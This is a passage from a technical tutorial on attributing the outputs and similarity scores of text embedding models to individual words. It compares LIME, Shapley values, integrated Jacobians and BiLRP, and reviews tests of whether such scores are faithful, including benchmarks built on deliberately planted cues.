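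Captum's *LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification* explains a news classifier that, like the toy model, averages word vectors and applies a linear layer. For the text, the tutorial uses LimeBase, a more flexible class than the ordinary Lime, with a function that removes words. Lime would replace those words with baseline values, which would distort the average.

Captum also has two classes for describing text inputs. TextTokenInput treats each token as a feature, and TextTemplateInput lets the user mark segments such as phrases or sentences. Captum's *Utilities* says that only certain classes, such as LLMAttribution, accept them "for now", and the developers plan to extend text support to all methods. LLMAttribution can run FeatureAblation, Lime, KernelShap and both of Captum's Shapley classes. However, Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* describes it as a tool for models that generate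 text, so it doesn't fit an encoder with a classification head. The ordinary classes expect tensors, like the row of ones above, but the function can still call TextTemplateInput's to_model_input method to build each text. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* gives 0.9.0 as the current release, and it's worth checking the documentation of the installed version because text support may change.

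### The cost in calls

With a closed encoder, the main burden is the number of texts to embed. For KernelSHAP's sample size, the table uses a common rule of 2n + 2,048 subsets for n units.

| Method | Texts besides the original | 200 words | 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n | 200 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, sampled | 2n + 2,048 | 2,448 | 2,088 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ, counting the original | about 10⁶⁰ | 1,048,576 |

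LIME doesn't require a fixed number of samples. The Captum tutorial uses 32,000 for a news item of 58 tokens, which takes 22 seconds because the small model runs locally. A service that handled 10 texts a second would need almost an hour. SEDC has to embed 2,895 texts to find a 15-word explanation in a 200-word document if it never backtracks.

For up to 11 units, exact Shapley values need fewer texts than the sampling rule (2,048 compared with 2,070 at 11 units), so a document with ten sentences doesn't need sampling.

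### Words, sentences or paragraphs

Scoring larger units, such as sentences, takes less computation and may also make the scores more stable. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared tokens and sentences as units for explaining four transformer classifiers on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They ran SHAP ten times on each text and measured how much the top quarter of the units overlapped between runs. The typical overlap was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences across all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

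This only worked when they deleted whole sentences. When they instead added up SHAP's token scores for each sentence, the results often varied more than the token scores did. Sentence scores also agreed better than token scores between two separately trained copies of the same classifier in eight of the twelve combinations, but for the Wikipedia articles, token scores agreed better with all four models.

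Zafar and colleagues also had people label texts with important words highlighted, important sentences highlighted or no highlighting:

| Share of correct labels | No highlighting | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Their accuracy tests don't support their conclusion that sentences are significantly more effective than words. The difference between words and sentences had a p-value of 0.03 for the reviews and 0.10 for the articles, both above the threshold of 0.017 after correcting for multiple comparisons. On the reviews, people did best without any highlighting. The evidence that sentences are more stable is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they help readers.

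The experiments didn't include paragraphs. Scoring paragraphs requires embedding even fewer extra texts, but a high score doesn't show which part of the paragraph mattered. A practical compromise is to score the paragraphs first and then examine the highest-scoring one more closely. In a document with 20 paragraphs of 10 sentences, each 20 words long, leave-one-out scoring of every word requires embedding 4,000 extra texts. Scoring the paragraphs, then the sentences of one paragraph, then the words of one sentence requires only 50. This search can miss evidence spread thinly over many paragraphs, and long paragraphs tend to get larger scores because they contain more words.

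### Broken sentences and repeated evidence

Deleting words at random produces texts that nobody would write, and the encoder may respond to them in unusual ways. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict long hospital stays from discharge summaries, then made 500 versions of an invented note by masking random words. The model gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including some that were close to nonsense. Miok and colleagues see this as a fundamental flaw in perturbation methods. But a broken note can still contain "diabetes" and "chronic disease", and a model that relies on such words should still give a high probability. The test shows that the model can predict a long stay without grammatical text, but it doesn't show that the model's responses to broken text are misleading.

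More natural changes to the text reduce the problem. Captum's tutorial on language models uses a prompt about a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. It replaces the city with Seattle instead of deleting it, changes the city and state together so that they still match, and averages the results over several replacements. For a complaint, one could replace "late refund" with "prompt refund" or "late parcel". Each score then measures a word's effect relative to the chosen replacements. Treating phrases as units also keeps terms like "chronic kidney disease" together.

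Long documents often repeat their evidence. If a customer complains about the delay in ten different sentences, deleting any one of them barely changes the prediction, so leave-one-out could make all ten look unimportant. The Captum tutorial describes a similar model, which predicts that someone plays golf if they are a lawyer or live in Palm Coast. If both are true, deleting either fact alone changes nothing. Shapley values and LIME handle this better because they also delete the facts together, and a minimal deletion set would contain both. Martens and Provost's search found an average of 25 different explanations per page for the linear classifier, which suggests that repeated evidence is common. Any one of these explanations may therefore leave out words that mattered.

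### Random results

LIME and sampled Shapley values can change from run to run because each run draws different subsets. Fixing the random seed makes the numbers reproducible but no more accurate. It's better to run the method several times and take more samples until the ranking stops changing, or to use few enough units to try every subset.

Doc2Vec's random inference makes even leave-one-out unstable. The remedy is to infer several vectors for each version of the text and average the predictions. Suppose the prediction for the same text varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 20 runs for each version, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

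0.3 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.09

A score of 0.5 would then be clear, while 0.1 could easily be noise. Longer inference may also reduce the variation. Scoring this way takes 20 times as many inferences, so it is usually more realistic to score sentences than words.

### Do transformers fit the additive form?

LIME fits a model in which each word adds a fixed amount to the output. Readers tend to treat Shapley values the same way, expecting that removing a word with a score of 2 will lower the output by 2. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that this form is wrong for transformers. An additive model has the form

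f(x) = b + w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₙ)

where w(tᵢ) is the weight of the token at position i. They prove that a transformer without position information can't compute such a function, unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof uses a text that repeats one token. Attention weights add up to 1, so attention returns a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. If all the tokens are the same, this average is the same for one copy as for ten, and so is the output. An additive model would add w for each copy. Like the transformer, the toy classifier gives "late", "late late" and "late late late" the same score, 8. An additive model that gave "late" a score of 8 would give the other two 16 and 24.

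Real transformers do have position information, so in theory they can count copies. But Leemann and colleagues argue that undoing the averaging for every possible text would take an unreasonably large network. They trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule. When they repeated the word "perfect", the models' outputs stayed almost constant instead of rising.

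Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token a value v and an importance s:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(tⱼ))

The output is a weighted average of the values, and the importances determine the weights. With equal importances and the values −1, 8 and 2, SLALOM reproduces the toy classifier's output for all seven subsets of document A. The LIME fit above is off by as much as 1.25, and more samples wouldn't help because it already used every subset. When Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens from real reviews, SLALOM predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less error than the next best method.

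Leemann and colleagues go too far in concluding that additive explanations can't describe transformers well. Their theorem shows that no single set of weights is exactly right for every text, but LIME and SHAP only need to approximate the model around one document. Shapley values also divide up the total output correctly for any function, additive or not. And when Leemann and colleagues tested how well each method ranked the words, SHAP tied with SLALOM for the best average result. So additive scores can be a good guide to which words matter most, but adding up the scores of five words isn't a reliable way to predict what happens when all five are deleted. It's safer to delete the five words and embed the text again, which takes one more call.

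## Explaining why two documents have similar vectors

Many search systems have no head and rank documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The number to explain is then a similarity between two texts, most simply the dot product

s = F(a) · F(b)

Documents A ("the late refund") and B ("a slow reply") both have the vector (1, 1), so their similarity, measured by the dot product, is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. The dot product multiplies each coordinate of one vector by the same coordinate of the other, so how much "late" contributes depends on what the other document contains.

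For this reason, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó write in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) that methods like Integrated Gradients don't directly apply to similarity models. Opitz and colleagues also say that scores for single words are not sufficient. They are right if the question is which words match each other. But Integrated Gradients works as usual if one of the two documents stays fixed, and that is enough to answer many of the questions people ask about search results.

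### Holding one document fixed

If document B is held fixed, the similarity is a linear head with B's vector as its weights. With a zero baseline, the words of document A get 0 for "the", 4/3 for "late" and 2/3 for "refund", which add up to 2. Holding A fixed instead gives the words of document B 0 for "a", 1 for "slow" and 1 for "reply".

The method needs only a stored vector for the document that is held fixed. A company with an index of vectors and a working query encoder can therefore find out which words of a query made a document match, even if it no longer has the document's text. To score the document's own words, it needs the text and the document encoder.

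In *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers*, Yüksel and Kamps (2025) used this method to study how extra training on a new subject changes a search encoder. Training on artificial queries generated from the new collection raised NDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, from 0.651 to 0.716 on medical papers about Covid and from 0.267 to 0.368 on financial questions. They replaced the query with padding while keeping the document fixed, then did the reverse, and added up each word's scores over the top 25 documents. For a question about investing in gold, "is" and "french" had high scores with the original encoder, while "hedge" and "gold" did with the adapted one.

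The word scores come from a small sample of queries, so they are only suggestive. The evidence on titles is stronger because it covers a relevant document for every query in the Covid collection. Titles tended to lower the similarity in the original encoder and raise it in the adapted one. The extra training put each paper's title before its text, which the original training did not, so the adapted encoder may have learned to rely on the beginning of a document, whether or not a title is there.

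Newer work uses the same approach for practical purposes. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies it to systems that retrieve documents for a language model to use in its answer. *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (2026) averages each query word's scores over the top documents and treats words with low or negative averages as candidates for rewriting. When similarity is a dot product, this average equals the word's score against the average of the documents' vectors, so one run of Integrated Gradients could replace a separate run for each document.

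A user may also want to know why one document ranked above another. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) studies embedding models that write out some reasoning before they produce a vector. It scores each generated token by its effect on the similarity to the correct candidate, minus its effect on the similarity to a plausible but wrong one. If the toy example had a third message with the vector (1, 0), its similarity to document A would be 1, which is 1 less than document B's. The words' scores for document B minus their scores for the third message are −1/3 for "the", 4/3 for "late" and 0 for "refund". Document B ranks higher because of "late", since "refund" adds the same amount to both similarities.

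### A score for every pair of words

Holding document B fixed gives "the" a score of 0, which could mean that the word has no effect or that several effects cancel. Scores for pairs of words can distinguish these cases. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from the fact that if the encoder is linear, the similarity splits exactly into contributions from pairs of inputs. For the toy encoder, a pair's score is the dot product of the two token vectors divided by 9, since each document averages three tokens:

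| | a | slow | reply | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| late | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
| refund | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The match between "late" and "slow" accounts for two thirds of the similarity. "The" does have an effect, but its pair with "slow" cancels its pair with "reply". The sums in the last column and last row are the scores from holding one document fixed. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes the more general relationship, in which adding up scores for pairs gives the scores for single inputs.

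### Integrated Jacobians

A transformer isn't linear, so the dot products of its starting token vectors don't add up to the similarity. Möller and colleagues solve this by extending Integrated Gradients to two inputs. Integrated Gradients explains the difference in output between a document and a baseline. Their method explains a difference between two such differences:

[s(a, b) − s(r, b)] − [s(a, r′) − s(r, r′)]

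Here r and r′ are baselines, called references, for the two documents. The first bracket is how much more similar b is to a than to a's reference. The second is the same difference for b's reference. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the part of the similarity that depends on a and b together.

The derivation then has four steps:

1. Rewrite the expression as a double integral of the second derivative ∂²s/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ, where x moves from r to a and y moves from r′ to b.
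2. Insert s = Σ Fₖ(x) Fₖ(y), where k runs over the coordinates of the document vector. Since Fₖ(x) doesn't depend on y, and Fₖ(y) doesn't depend on x, the double integral splits into a product of two single integrals.
3. Let x move in a straight line from r to a, and average the derivatives along it:

   (Jₐ)ₖᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂Fₖ(r + α(a − r))/∂xᵢ dα

   A table with the derivative of every output with respect to every input is called a Jacobian, so Jₐ is an integrated Jacobian. The other document has its own, J_b.
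4. Multiply by the distances from the references. The score for input coordinates i and j is

   Aᵢⱼ = (a − r)ᵢ × (Jₐᵀ J_b)ᵢⱼ × (b − r′)ⱼ

Adding up the scores for all the coordinates of two tokens gives one number per pair of tokens. For a sentence of 20 tokens and one of 30, these numbers form a matrix of 20 rows and 30 columns.

The result is easier to see from the tables of contributions that Integrated Gradients gives for every coordinate. The row for "late" is (0, 4/3) and the row for "slow" is (0, 1). The score of a pair is the dot product of its two rows, here 4/3. A team that saved these tables can therefore explain the similarity of any two documents in the collection, even if it no longer has the encoder.

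The two encoders can be different. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) uses the derivation to match words with parts of an image, and the derivation would work equally well for a search system with separate encoders for queries and documents.

### The reference and the shift

The pair scores add up to the four-term expression above, which for a dot product equals

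(F(a) − F(r)) · (F(b) − F(r′))

This is the similarity itself only if the references have zero vectors. It's hard to find a text with a zero vector, so Möller and colleagues use padding of the same length as the document and subtract its vector from the document's:

F(x) = F′(x) − F′(r)

where F′ is the original encoder. The reference now has a zero vector by construction.

The shift changes the model. If the toy encoder's padding token has the vector (0, 1), documents A and B both move from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and their similarity falls from 2 to 1. The change can differ between pairs of documents, so rankings can change too. Möller and colleagues therefore fine-tune the shifted encoder, and the resulting scores explain this new encoder rather than the one already in use.

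As with single documents, the baseline affects the scores. With the padding reference, the pair "refund" and "reply" scores 7/9 and the pair "late" and "slow" scores 2/3, so the strongest match changes.

The first version of the method used a plain dot product because a zero vector can't be scaled to length one. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024), in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, bring back cosine similarity and argue that this is safe because the numerical calculation never evaluates the reference itself. This isn't enough, because the scaled toy classifier's scores kept growing as the points approached the zero vector. A safer approach is to compute the matrix without scaling and then divide every entry by the product of the two documents' final vector lengths. The entries then add up to the cosine similarity, although they ignore how each word changed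 those lengths.

### What exact scores cost in accuracy

The 2024 paper measures how much accuracy the shift costs. It compares four versions of the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 on the STS benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. The figures are rank correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100:

| Version | Correlation | Pair scores |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 83.4 | approximate |
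| Fine-tuned, no shift | 87.8 | approximate |
| Fine-tuned, shifted, cosine | 87.5 | exact |
| Fine-tuned, shifted, dot product (2023 version) | 86.0 | exact |

The fair comparison is between 87.5 and 87.8, since both versions had the same training, and the difference of 0.3 was not statistically significant. Exact scores therefore seem to reduce performance very little, at least for an encoder that can already compare sentences. In the 2023 experiments, a plain RoBERTa model without that earlier training reached 86.1 with the standard setup but only 77.7 with the shift. These tests also cover only sentence similarity, so the effect on a search engine could be different.

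The formula is exact, but a computer has to approximate its integrals. For the MPNet encoder, 50 points per path brought the pair scores at layer nine within about 0.005 of the similarity. Layer seven needed 1,000 points for an error of about 0.002. For shallower layers, the error had not started to converge even with 2,500 points. An equally deep RoBERTa model had an error of only about 0.01 at the input, so the difficulty depends heavily on the model.

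This is a serious limitation for MPNet, because at layer nine a position labelled "good" may also contain information from the "not" before it. The problem is worse at the output, where about 95% of the pair scores were positive, compared with 62% at layer eleven. In one example, the output scores showed none of the negative effect of "poorly".

### Scores for an unmodified encoder

Someone who can't retrain an encoder can skip the shift. Padding usually has a cosine similarity close to 0 with real sentences and close to 1 with other padding, so the pair scores add up to roughly s + 1. In one example from the 2024 paper, two sentences had a similarity of 0.703. Their similarities to padding were 0.030 and 0.051, and the two padding texts had a similarity of 0.987. The pair scores therefore add up to

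0.703 − 0.030 − 0.051 + 0.987 = 1.609

More than half of this total is unrelated to the similarity of the two sentences, and nobody can tell how that part is divided among the pairs. Möller and colleagues found that 85.8% of similarities between sentences and padding were within 0.1 of zero. The rest can distort the scores more, but anyone can check a particular pair of sentences by computing the four terms.

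They also compared approximate scores from the unshifted fine-tuned model with exact scores from the shifted one. For sentence pairs with a similarity above 0.75, the rank correlation was 0.81 at layer eleven. For pairs above 0.5, it was 0.60 at layer ten and 0.40 at layer nine. The different cut-offs exaggerate the first drop somewhat, but with a constant cut-off of 0.5, the overlap between the ten strongest pairs also fell, from 0.83 at layer eleven to 0.60 at layer eight (1 is complete agreement). Agreement was worst for dissimilar sentences, which makes sense because almost the whole total then comes from the padding.

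Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the two models, since they were trained separately. Still, Opitz and colleagues seem to overstate the agreement when they say that the approximation correlates sufficiently with the exact method. It does so mainly near the output, where the scores are least informative about individual words.

The approximate scores are an exact breakdown of the similarity between the two vectors after subtracting each one's padding vector. This similarity is reasonable to measure, but the search system doesn't use it to rank documents.

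### BiLRP

Eberle and colleagues proposed another way to get a matrix of pairs, called BiLRP. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the value of an output and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (qⱼₖ / Σⱼ qⱼₖ) × Rₖ

where qⱼₖ is the contribution of unit j to unit k in the next layer. BiLRP does this separately for every coordinate of both document vectors. This gives a table for each document with a row per token and a column per coordinate, and the dot products of the rows are the pair scores.

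Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP therefore combine their tables in the same way but compute them differently. Integrated Jacobians average ordinary derivatives over many points between a reference and the document. BiLRP uses only the document itself and replaces the ordinary derivatives with special rules. It needs no padding, shift or fine-tuning. For the toy encoder with zero references, both methods give the matrix above.

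Without these rules, relevance can disappear or multiply as it passes through a transformer. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) treats the attention weights as constants, along with the number by which each layer divides its values to normalise them. The pair scores then add up to approximately the similarity, with a small remainder from constants inside the layers. A disadvantage is that a word gets no credit for changing the attention weights of other words.

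To test the method, Vasileiou and Eberle trained a BERT model to count the nouns that two sentences share, so they knew which word pairs should matter. BiLRP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct pairs. Comparing BERT's token vectors reached 0.67, and a method based on ordinary second derivatives reached 0.62. The test did not include integrated Jacobians, so it doesn't show whether they are better than BiLRP. It also assumes that the model learned to count by matching the nouns, which its high accuracy makes likely.

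### What encoders match

Results from both methods show that encoders rely heavily on nouns and verbs. In the 2024 tests by Möller and colleagues, the words in the strongest pairs often had the same grammatical role, such as two subjects or two objects. But no combination dominated, and subject pairs made up only about 7% of the strongest pairs.

Most troublingly, Möller and colleagues conclude that these encoders mostly ignore negation. They took 87 sentences containing "not" and compared each with the same sentence without it. "Not" should lower the similarity, but its total score was negative in only about 16% of cases for the off-the-shelf encoder and 9% for the exact one, and it was usually small.

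The scores alone don't quite prove this, because attention may have moved some of the effect of "not" to the word it negates. One matrix in the 2023 paper does connect "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other. But a test cited by Opitz and colleagues supports the conclusion. Retrieval models had to rank documents that differed only by a negation, and most did no better than random guessing.

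Opposites cause a similar problem. In pairs such as "This house is pretty" and "This house is ugly", the two adjectives scored lower than synonyms did, but rarely below zero. The encoder apparently treats "pretty" and "ugly" as related words, which is correct, even though the sentences have opposite meanings.

The choice of a shared word can also affect the similarity score more than it should. Möller and colleagues compared "A puppy was born in X" with a question about how many hurricanes occur in X each year. The off-the-shelf encoder gave a similarity above 0.3 when X was Auckland or Cambodia, but only 0.13 when X was the USA. A search for a rare place name could therefore return irrelevant documents because they mention it.

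Vasileiou and Eberle found other shortcuts. In a BERT model with average pooling that had not been trained to compare sentences, the strongest matches were between the two texts' end markers. This pattern was much weaker in Sentence-BERT. For biomedical texts, both models relied mainly on repeated or closely related words, such as "leukemia" appearing in both texts. Relying on shared words works when two texts are similar but makes it harder to recognise dissimilar texts that use the same vocabulary. All these encoders are several years old, and current ones may behave differently.

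### Long documents

Both methods need more computation as vectors get larger. BiLRP needs one backward pass for every coordinate of each document's vector, so two vectors of 768 numbers need 1,536 passes. Vasileiou and Eberle report about two minutes per sentence pair on a GPU with 12 GB of memory. Vectors of 3,072 numbers would need four times as many passes. Integrated Jacobians also repeat the calculation at every point of the path, so 50 points require 76,800 gradient calculations, though a GPU can process many of them together. The amount of computation may be one reason the retrieval studies from 2026 hold one text fixed, which requires only one gradient per point.

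Memory use also grows with document length. In a network that uses 768 numbers per token, the full Jacobian for a 200-token document contains about 118 million numbers, which take up roughly 0.5 gigabytes at 32 bits each. For 8,192 tokens, it takes up about 19 gigabytes. Adding up each token's coordinates after every backward pass avoids storing the full Jacobian and leaves a table of about 25 megabytes for the longer document. The longer document needs the same number of passes, but each pass takes longer.

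Even with enough memory to score every pair of tokens, nobody could read all the scores, because two documents of 8,192 tokens each have 67 million pairs. Showing only the strongest pairs can be misleading. In the 2023 experiments on sentences, the top 5% of pair scores added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the pairs to bring it below 5 points. Adding up the token scores for each pair of paragraphs is safer because the sums still add up to the same total. Two documents with 40 paragraphs each then need only 1,600 numbers, and a reader can examine the words within the strongest paragraph pairs.

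The experiments with both methods used sentence pairs, so there is little evidence about how well the methods work on long documents. Opitz and colleagues speculate that broad patterns, such as shared topics, may carry over, but that token scores may need further explanation.

### Pair scores from a closed encoder

With a closed encoder, one can delete a word from each document and use the same difference of differences as Möller and colleagues. If A∖i is document A without word i, the score of a pair is

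dᵢⱼ = (F(A) − F(A∖i)) · (F(B) − F(B∖j))

For "late" and "slow", the differences are (−0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, 1), so the score is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. For "refund" and "reply", the score is 0.75. As with leave-one-out scores for a single document, the toy encoder's pair scores add up to zero, not to the similarity of 2.

This method takes little compute because each shortened text is embedded only once and that embedding is reused across pairs. Two documents of 200 words each need 400 extra embeddings to score all 40,000 word pairs. Like leave-one-out, the method can miss repeated evidence. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) addresses this by hiding words and image parts together in many combinations, then estimating scores for single tokens and for pairs. The same idea would work for two texts, but it needs more calls to the encoder.

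## Testing whether token scores reflect the model

Different methods gave "refund" in document A scores of 2/3, 0.25 and −0.5, and each score is correct for the comparison its method makes. Readers can check this by hand in the toy model but not in a real encoder, where it's easy to trust a heat map just because it highlights sensible words. Researchers have developed several tests of whether token scores reflect what the model does, but each can miss something.

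### Faithful or just plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. A clerk asked to mark the important words in "the late refund" would probably choose "late" and "refund". That choice would be half wrong for the toy classifier, because deleting "refund" raises the complaint score from 3 to 3.5.

ERASER, a collection of text datasets, includes the words that people marked as evidence for each label. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, methods that do well on tests of whether they reflect the model often fail to find these words. The model may rely on other words, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the methods.

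In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured faithfulness and agreement with human markings for three language models, using about 400 sentence pairs per model. The correlation between the two was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. The samples were too small to rule out a correlation of about 0.1, but even that would make agreement with people poor evidence of faithfulness.

### Deleting or keeping the top words

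The two most common tests change the text. Let r be the highest-scored words in the text x. With F for the encoder and g for the head, as before,

comprehensiveness = g(F(x)) − g(F(x without r))

sufficiency = g(F(x)) − g(F(r alone))

If r contains the words the model relied on, deleting them should lower the output a lot, and keeping only them should lower it very little. For document A, "late" has a comprehensiveness of 2.5 and a sufficiency of −5. The sufficiency is negative because "late" on its own scores 8, which is higher than the full document's score. "Refund" does worse on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of −0.5 and a sufficiency of 1.

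Like leave-one-out, comprehensiveness can miss words whose evidence is repeated elsewhere in the text. It also favors methods that work by deletion. No method can beat leave-one-out on a comprehensiveness test of single words, because the test repeats leave-one-out's calculation. Sufficiency doesn't penalize an explanation for omitting words that count against the prediction. In document A, "late" passes the sufficiency test easily, although "the" lowers the score by 2 and a full explanation should mention it.

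Both results depend on how many words r contains. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tests its method on several text classifiers by removing tokens, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most relevant. It summarises each run by the area under a curve, which avoids choosing a single cut-off.

A high comprehensiveness score can also be meaningless, because deleting almost any words may damage the output. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare the top words with random sets of the same size. In a test on steps of written reasoning, this comparison and the raw comprehensiveness score led to different conclusions in 44% of cases. In 92% of those cases, the raw score looked good but the steps scored no better than random ones.

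They also ran the comparison on BERT, keeping the top 20% of tokens in each text. The table shows how much of the prediction these tokens preserved (higher is better) and the share of texts in which they did significantly better than random tokens. SST-2 contains short excerpts from film reviews, while IMDB contains full reviews.

| Method | SST-2, preserved | SST-2, significant | IMDB, preserved | IMDB, significant |
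|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.617 | 11.4% | 0.182 | 0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.492 | 0% | 0.149 | 0% |
| Attention weights | 0.398 | 0% | 0.385 | 33.2% |
| Gradient | 0.394 | 0% | 0.519 | 57.4% |

The plain gradient came last on the short texts and first on the long ones. On three other datasets, no method did significantly better than random for any text. Integrated Gradients had a significance rate of 0% on all five datasets, although Basu and Chakraborty describe its results on encoders as strong.

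The rates of 0% are weaker evidence against the explanations than they seem, because the test could have missed dozens of good ones. With 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple testing covered all 500 texts in a dataset, as the description suggests, about 50 of them had to reach that minimum before any could count as significant.

The test result can also depend on how the words are removed. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models both by deleting words and by replacing them with words from other texts. For attention scores from Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the top-scoring words beat random ones 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5, the two figures were almost the same, 77.3% and 77.5%. Changing the removal method reversed the conclusion in 5 of 28 cases, so it's worth trying at least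 two methods.

### Randomising the weights

If a method's scores depend on what the model learned, they should change when random weights replace the learned ones. Zafar and colleagues randomised every layer of a BERT film-review classifier except the encoder and compared the top-scoring quarter of each review's sentences before and after. In almost half of the reviews, the two selections shared no sentences.

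They take this as a good sign, but unrelated rankings would give a similar result. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two randomly chosen pairs share no sentence 54% of the time. A method that returned random numbers would pass this test, so the test can rule out some bad methods but can't show that a method is good.

A method can also fail the test when its scores are correct. In an embedding classifier, the head is the only part outside the encoder. Suppose a random head for the toy model has the weights (1, 3) instead of (1, 2). With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives −2/3 for "the", 4 for "late" and 2/3 for "refund", the same order as before. The unchanged order is correct because "late" moves the vector furthest and many heads will respond to it. A high overlap between the scores before and after randomisation is much more suspicious if the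 encoder is randomised as well.

### Planting a cue in text

None of these tests has a right answer known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created one by training a model to rely on a known cue. They added artificial examples to three datasets, making each 20% larger. In each artificial example, one or two special tokens determined the label regardless of the rest of the text. The simplest cue was a single token, and a harder one was a pair whose order determined the label.

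They then checked that the model had learned the cue. On test texts where only the cue predicted the label, their BERT models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained without the cue were right 50% of the time. The planted tokens must therefore have been the most important ones. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT:

| Method | SST-2, one token | IMDB, one token | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDB, ordered pair |
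|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean of the coordinates | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The methods in the first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce each token's gradient to one number. The padding baseline, which Captum's BERT tutorial uses, did particularly badly. Increasing the number of integration points from 100 to 1,000 barely helped, so the problem wasn't a poor approximation of the integral.

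These results don't show that gradient length is the best method in general. It is never negative, so it can find a suspicious token but can't show a customer whether the word counted for or against them. On an LSTM, an older type of network, it ranked only about half of the planted tokens at the top for ordered pairs in these two datasets, while Integrated Gradients with the better settings ranked roughly 70% to 85% there. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once. Someone who needs to find a certain kind of cue should therefore test their own model with that kind of cue.

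### The Captum benchmark on images

Captum's methods had similar trouble with images. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers to give a wrong label whenever a small picture, such as a smiley, appeared in the image. They ran 16 Captum methods on 100 images containing these patches and measured how well each heat map matched the patch's location. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the classifier.

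Only occlusion, which hides one region at a time, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and feature ablation but not Integrated Gradients, did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

The test may have favored occlusion, since hiding a region works well when the cue is a compact patch. It was also strict, because a map that highlighted only the smiley's eyes would match the patch poorly but still point a person to the problem. The ranking of methods may not hold for text, since a text has far fewer tokens than an image has pixels. But the benchmark shows that a method's inclusion in a widely used library is not evidence that it finds what a model relies on.

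### When methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from gradient length, the lowest from LIME and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it does.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) introduces a method called HTA and also finds disagreements when it compares HTA with other methods on negative film reviews. In one review, HTA gives the top score to "bless" and LIME gives it to "then". In another, which ends with "Rating: 4/10", HTA gives "10" a score of 0.869. That score could be faithful to the model even if it looks like noise to a reader. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT classifiers learned to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contained a rating like "3 out of 10".

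*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares rankings of 116 internal features in a sentiment model. The ranking from Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the one from another gradient method and moderately with the one from SHAP. Two gradient methods can share the same errors, so their strong agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Agreement between a gradient method and a deletion method is stronger evidence.

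A disagreement can also be harmless. The methods may be making different comparisons, as with the scores for "refund", and the user then has to decide which comparison they care about.

### What complete scores can't tell you

One might hope that completeness settles the matter, since the scores at least add up to something real. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that it doesn't for questions about how the model would respond if a feature changed a little. Examples are whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depends on the feature at all near its current value. The theorem has these conditions:

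- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.
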